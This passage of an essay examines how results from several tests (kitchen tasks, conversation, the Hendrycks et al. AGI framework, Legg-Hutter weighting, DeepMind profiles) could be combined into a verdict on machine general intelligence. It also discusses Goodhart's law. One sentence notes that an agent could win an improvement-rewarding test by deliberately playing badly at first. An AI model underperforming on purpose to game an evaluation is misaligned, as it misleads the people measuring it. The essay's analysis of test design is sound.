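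The requirements that exclude the most people are not always the ones that stop machines. Few humans could pass exams in 57 subjects, but current models nearly can. Robots apparently can't build a model car from instructions, though many patient adults could. Removing the exams would therefore make the general question much fairer to humans without helping a machine pass much sooner.

Some people think the same question is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities, might qualify. Traders put the chance at 76% that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't be general enough to be called AGI, though only a few people have traded, with play money. Both complaints can be right, because a list can require more knowledge than any person has without requiring the system to learn anything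 new.

A combined test doesn't have to exclude most people. Nearly any adult could pass one that required only making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and holding a two-hour conversation.

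## How should several results become one verdict?

A test that combined making coffee in a stranger's kitchen with a two-hour conversation would produce two results. If a machine did well on one part and badly on the other, the verdict could depend on how the examiners combined the results. They could require a pass on every part, as Barnett's Metaculus question does, or score each part and take the average. They could also publish the separate scores without calculating a total.

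### Passing every part

An example with invented numbers shows what a second test can add. Suppose a generally intelligent system passes the kitchen test 80% of the time and any other system passes it 20% of the time. The conversation test has the same rates. Before any testing, we think a candidate has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent.

Out of 1,000 such candidates, 100 would be general and 900 wouldn't. In the kitchen, 80 of the general systems and 180 of the others would pass, so a system that passed would have an 80 in 260 chance of being general, or about 31%. If the conversation results were independent of the kitchen results within each group, 64 general systems and 36 others would pass both tests, so a system that passed both would have a 64% chance of being general.

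Now suppose that every non-general system that passes the household test uses a trick that also fools the conversation judges, and that every general system that passes one test passes both. The same 80 general and 180 non-general systems would then pass both tests, and the chance that a passing system is general would stay at 31%. The examiners would learn nothing more from holding 1,000 long conversations.

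| How the results are related | General systems that pass both | Other systems that pass both | Chance that a system passing both is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in both groups | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Independent for general systems, but half the others that pass in the kitchen also pass the conversation | 64 | 90 | 42% |
| Any system that passes one test passes both | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Independent for general systems, but every other system that passes in the kitchen also passes the conversation | 64 | 180 | 26% |

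The last row is the most surprising, because passing both tests is weaker evidence of general intelligence than passing the kitchen test alone. Adding the conversation test rules out some of the general systems that passed the kitchen test, but none of the impostors.

A formula makes the reason clearer. Write $G$ for a general system, $N$ for any other system, $K$ for a pass in the kitchen and $C$ for a pass in the conversation. Then

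$$\frac{P(G \mid K, C)}{P(N \mid K, C)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(K \mid G)}{P(K \mid N)} \times \frac{P(C \mid K, G)}{P(C \mid K, N)}$$

If the results are independent, the odds are 1/9 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 9. Only the last factor comes from the conversation. Among systems that passed in the kitchen, it is the rate at which general systems pass the conversation divided by the rate at which other systems do. If the two rates are equal, the factor is 1 and the conversation doesn't change the odds.

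Requiring a system to pass every part also produces more false fails. If the results are independent, a general system fails at least one of two tests 36% of the time, compared with 20% for a single test. With ten tests at these invented rates, it would fail at least one 89% of the time. Marcus and Brundage's rule is much more lenient, since it lets a system miss two tasks out of ten. At the same rates, a general system would satisfy it 68% of the time, and any other system less than once in 10,000 attempts.

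The pass-every-part rule also discards information, because it gives the same verdict to a system that fails one test as to a system that fails both. In the two-test example, a system that passes one test and fails the other has the same 10% chance of being general as it had before the tests, because the two results cancel out. A system that fails both has a chance of about 0.7%.

### Do the kitchen and the conversation have different weaknesses?

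Combining tests helps most when their weaknesses differ, and at first sight these two differ a lot. A developer could game the kitchen test by rehearsing in the house, or pass it honestly with a network that had learned only to make coffee. A persona that excuses ignorance and keeps its answers short could help a machine pass the conversation. None of these methods would help with the other test. General systems would also tend to fail the two tests for different reasons, such as weak fingers in the kitchen and a poor imitation of human small talk in the conversation.

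The two tests share some weaknesses. For example, a hidden person could steer the robot and then type its replies. Examiners who can take only one precaution should probably guard against this, because it would defeat both tests.

The developer's budget is a less obvious link between the two results. A company could build a narrow coffee robot and a separate chatbot and put them in the same machine. The two would share no tricks, but a company with enough money and motivation to build one would probably have enough to build the other. A non-general system that passed the kitchen test would therefore be more likely than other non-general systems to pass the conversation test. This would matter more as the combined test became famous, so results from before anyone was trying to win it could make the two parts look more independent than they would later be.

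Nobody seems to have put the same system through both tests, so there are no real figures for the overlap. I can only guess, but the second row of the table, which assumes that half the impostors that pass one test also pass the other, seems a more cautious starting point than full independence.

### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 on each of written exams, programming and conversation, but 5 on kitchen tasks. Its arithmetic mean score is 72.5. A system that scored 72.5 in all four areas would have the same mean, even though it would be much better at kitchen tasks such as making coffee.

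The geometric mean, which for four scores is the fourth root of their product, is about 45.5. Because it multiplies the scores, one very low score pulls it down far. The strictest rule is to take the minimum, which is 5.

| Rule | Scores of 95, 95, 95 and 5 | After the 5 rises to 10 | After one 95 rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 72.5 | 73.75 | 73.75 |
| Geometric mean | 45.5 | 54.1 | 46.1 |
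| Minimum | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Five extra points on any test raise the arithmetic mean by the same amount, so a developer who finds exam points easier to gain than kitchen points has no reason to work on kitchen tasks. Five extra kitchen points raise the geometric mean about 15 times as much as five extra exam points, and only a higher kitchen score raises the minimum.

Averages cause less trouble with human candidates, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a high average is unlikely to fail completely at a quarter of the tasks. Machines don't reliably follow this pattern, so an average is a less reliable guide to what they can do.

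However, the strict rules, the geometric mean and the minimum, can badly misjudge people. A profoundly deaf person might score zero on a hearing test, which would make their overall score zero under either rule, however well they did at everything else. The arithmetic mean would work much better here. Whether a strength should make up for a weakness depends on whether general intelligence requires the weak ability, and we can't determine that from a formula for combining scores.

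### Ten components and one percentage

The best-known recent attempt to average results is *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Gary Marcus. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten components using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists based on which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

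Each component is worth 10%. The scores below are percentage points out of that ten.

| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
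| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are now old, so their totals don't show where AI stands in late 2026. Both scored zero for memory storage, which means neither could retain new experiences, such as the plot of a film the user had shown it the previous weekend. Both also lost points on retrieval because they often made things up.

Hendrycks and colleagues left movement and touch out of their score because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Some of their tasks involve physical situations, such as choosing the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but the system only has to pick the right picture. If movement had been an eleventh component of equal weight and GPT-5 had scored zero on it, its total would have been 52%.

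The framework describes tasks and gives examples rather than setting fixed questions, and anyone can test a system on the tasks and judge the result by hand. This makes it harder to game by memorising answers, but two graders could reasonably reach different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% signifies AGI. Ten components can average 100% only if each is perfect, so their verdict requires a system to pass every part. The averaging affects only how close a system appears to be before it reaches 100%. They warn that the average can mislead even there, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

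### Criticism of the total

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thought the arithmetic mean was the wrong choice. He treated the different averages as members of one family:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on component $i$, $n$ is the number of components, and $p$ controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ approaches −∞, it approaches the minimum. Setting $p$ to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is about 17 for the scores of 95, 95, 95 and 5.

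Fourati didn't want to pick one value of $p$, so his own measure averages the results for all values between −1 and 1. GPT-5 falls from 58% under the arithmetic mean to 24% on this measure, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. (The published component scores for GPT-5 add up to 57, not 58.)

Fourati's geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16%, but that number depends heavily on how he handled the zero for memory storage. The zero would make the whole product zero, so he replaced it with a tiny positive floor. With the published component scores, a floor of one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, and a floor of one hundredth gives about 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to say which floor is right, and the gap between the two results is larger than most of the differences the measure is supposed to reveal.

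Fourati also imagined a successor to GPT-5 that differed only in scoring 30% on memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean, with the smaller floor, would jump from about 15% to 54%. Much of that jump comes from replacing GPT-5's zero with a nearly arbitrary number, though memory may well be important enough to justify a large jump.

He supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, where one version solved about 18% of the puzzles and another about 10%. This is weak support because a share of grid puzzles solved and an average of human-like abilities are on different scales, so there is no particular reason to expect them to agree.

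Fourati more usefully points out that the component scores are themselves averages. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Its 6 out of 10 for auditory processing includes zeros for rhythm and musical judgement. Someone who read only the ten component scores would miss these gaps.

An early online critic objected to a different part of the framework. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long context windows and external search as "capability contortions", which use a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with a long context window can keep a whole conversation in view instead of remembering it. The critic asked why writing out a chain of reasoning wasn't also a contortion, since it uses skill at writing to make up for weak logic, and GPT-5 took the test in a mode that allowed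 it.

Hendrycks and colleagues distrust long contexts because these require a lot of computation and become unreliable when a task depends on weeks of experience. That seems right for the systems of 2025. But it is a prediction about performance, and an examiner could check it by giving a system a task that lasts weeks. If the system succeeded with the help of its notes, it would be odd to score its memory as zero.

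### Choosing the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten components equally but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. The choice of weights greatly affects the total. GPT-5 averages about 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 40% on the other seven components. It would score 74% if those first three made up 60% of the total, and 46% if they made up 10%.

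Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence combines results into one score by taking a weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards across every computable environment. Each environment has a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all the environments equally, because there are infinitely many. Equal weights above zero would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. People generally consider it intelligent to follow Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Legg and Hutter wanted their test to reward this on average, so they gave simpler environments more weight.

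This answer is principled, but it is awkward for testing household tasks because it gives complex environments very little weight. If the shortest program that simulated a house and its owner took a million bits, the house would have a weight of 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, so an agent could fail there completely and lose practically nothing. The measure is still a sum, so success in simple environments can make up for failure in complicated ones.

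Legg and Hutter suggest that the designer could give everyday environments more weight by measuring each environment's complexity relative to some background knowledge, such as the contents of Wikipedia. A program that could draw on descriptions of cups, taps and coffee would need fewer bits to generate a kitchen, so the kitchen would count for more. But the designer would then have to choose the background knowledge, and that choice would indirectly set the weights.

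Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, tried to turn the formula into a test that somebody could run. They replaced $K$ with a measure that adds the length of an environment's program to the logarithm of its running time. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time reduces an environment's weight as much as adding one bit to its program. An examiner would draw environments at random, with simpler and faster ones more likely, and take an ordinary average of the agent's results. The examiner could stop at any time, and more draws would give a more accurate estimate.

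They also separated learning from assessment. The agent can practise in an environment for as long as its time budget allows, and it decides when to start the attempts that count. This matters because, if a test rewarded improvement directly, an agent could win by deliberately playing badly at first.

Schaul and colleagues restricted the test to games to make it practical, and they accept that any such restriction introduces a bias. Leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues give pouring coffee a weight of zero, while a test split equally between kitchen tasks and conversation gives zero to calculus. People who disagree about whether intelligence needs a body will therefore disagree about the weights too.

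### A profile without a total

Examiners can avoid choosing weights for the components by reporting a profile of separate scores instead of adding them up. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's profile alongside its total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile with no total. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, and its co-authors include Shane Legg, who proposed the universal total in 2007.

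They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to use several basic faculties together. Examiners would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the system beat.

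This is easier to interpret than a percentage of full marks. A score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the exam was, but anyone can understand "better than 60% of adults". Burnell and colleagues also want examiners to report how uncertain each score is, keep the tasks private and have an independent party check the results. They illustrated the method with imaginary systems because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition.

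To judge from a profile whether a system is generally intelligent, a reader has to bring back some rule for combining the scores. Burnell and colleagues suggest how to interpret a few patterns. A system below the human median on any of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real settings.

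If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but most people would surely fall below the median on at least one. Nobody would conclude from this that they lacked general intelligence. The median is a sensible reference point for each faculty, but requiring it on all ten would set the bar well above "about human level".

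Profiles can also hide failures. Burnell and colleagues group physical movement under generation, along with speech, text and operating a computer. A system that writes well but can't hold a cup might still get a respectable generation score, depending on how the examiners combine the tasks, which Burnell and colleagues leave open.

They also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. A model with a notebook would get credit for what it could remember with the notebook, which seems fairer than giving it zero for memory. They acknowledge the drawback that a better harness would make the same model look more intelligent.

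### One more target

Someone proposed rating AI systems and people on a single numerical scale of general intelligence, built from several tests. David Manheim, who studies how metrics go wrong, replied that a compound metric was just another target. Goodhart's law applies to a total as much as to the scores that go into it. A company that wanted a higher score on Hendrycks and colleagues' framework could work on whichever of the ten components were easiest to improve.

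Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, explains that using several measures can make gaming harder, particularly when improving one gets in the way of improving another. But he warns that adding measures may not help if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't prevent cheating if they can cheat in every exam. The impostors that pass both tests in the probability example present the same problem.

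Each new measure also adds loopholes that the examiner has to find. A complicated total can make gaming harder to spot, because it is less obvious which part somebody has inflated. Manheim notes that examiners can use several measures without merging them into one number, which is an argument for reporting a profile of separate scores.

He discusses other remedies too, mostly with schools, universities and companies in mind. They carry over fairly easily to tests of machines.

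| Remedy | How it might work in a test of general intelligence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Developers don't know the tasks in advance | Secrets leak or people guess them, so the tasks need replacing |
| Choosing the measure afterwards | Examiners drop parts that look gamed | Developers may suspect favouritism |
| Randomisation | Examiners draw the tasks or their weights by lot | A candidate may simply be unlucky |
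| Human judgement | Judges or householders assess the result as well as a scoring program | Judges may be biased or inconsistent |
| Limiting maximisation | A pass mark replaces the race for the highest score | The result shows less about differences between systems |
| Pre-gaming | Examiners imagine how they would cheat, then close the loopholes | It takes time, and closing every loophole can make the rules too rigid |

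Choosing tasks at random could be very effective in a kitchen. Suppose examiners published a list of 100 household tasks and drew five after the developer had handed over the robot. A developer who had prepared the robot for only 20 of them would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of having prepared it for all five. If the examiners had announced the five tasks beforehand, the developer could have prepared the robot for those, and it could have passed every time.

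Choosing the measure after the test is riskier, because examiners might drop whichever part their preferred candidate failed. Manheim suggests choosing only among parts that everyone knew about in advance and having an uninvolved third party decide.

Examiners could pre-game the tests in practice as well as in imagination. Before testing any serious candidate, they could pay a team to build deliberately narrow systems and try to get them through both the kitchen test and the conversation test. If most of the systems that passed one test also passed the other, the examiners would know that the two tests shared a weakness. They could also replace one of the invented figures with a measured one.
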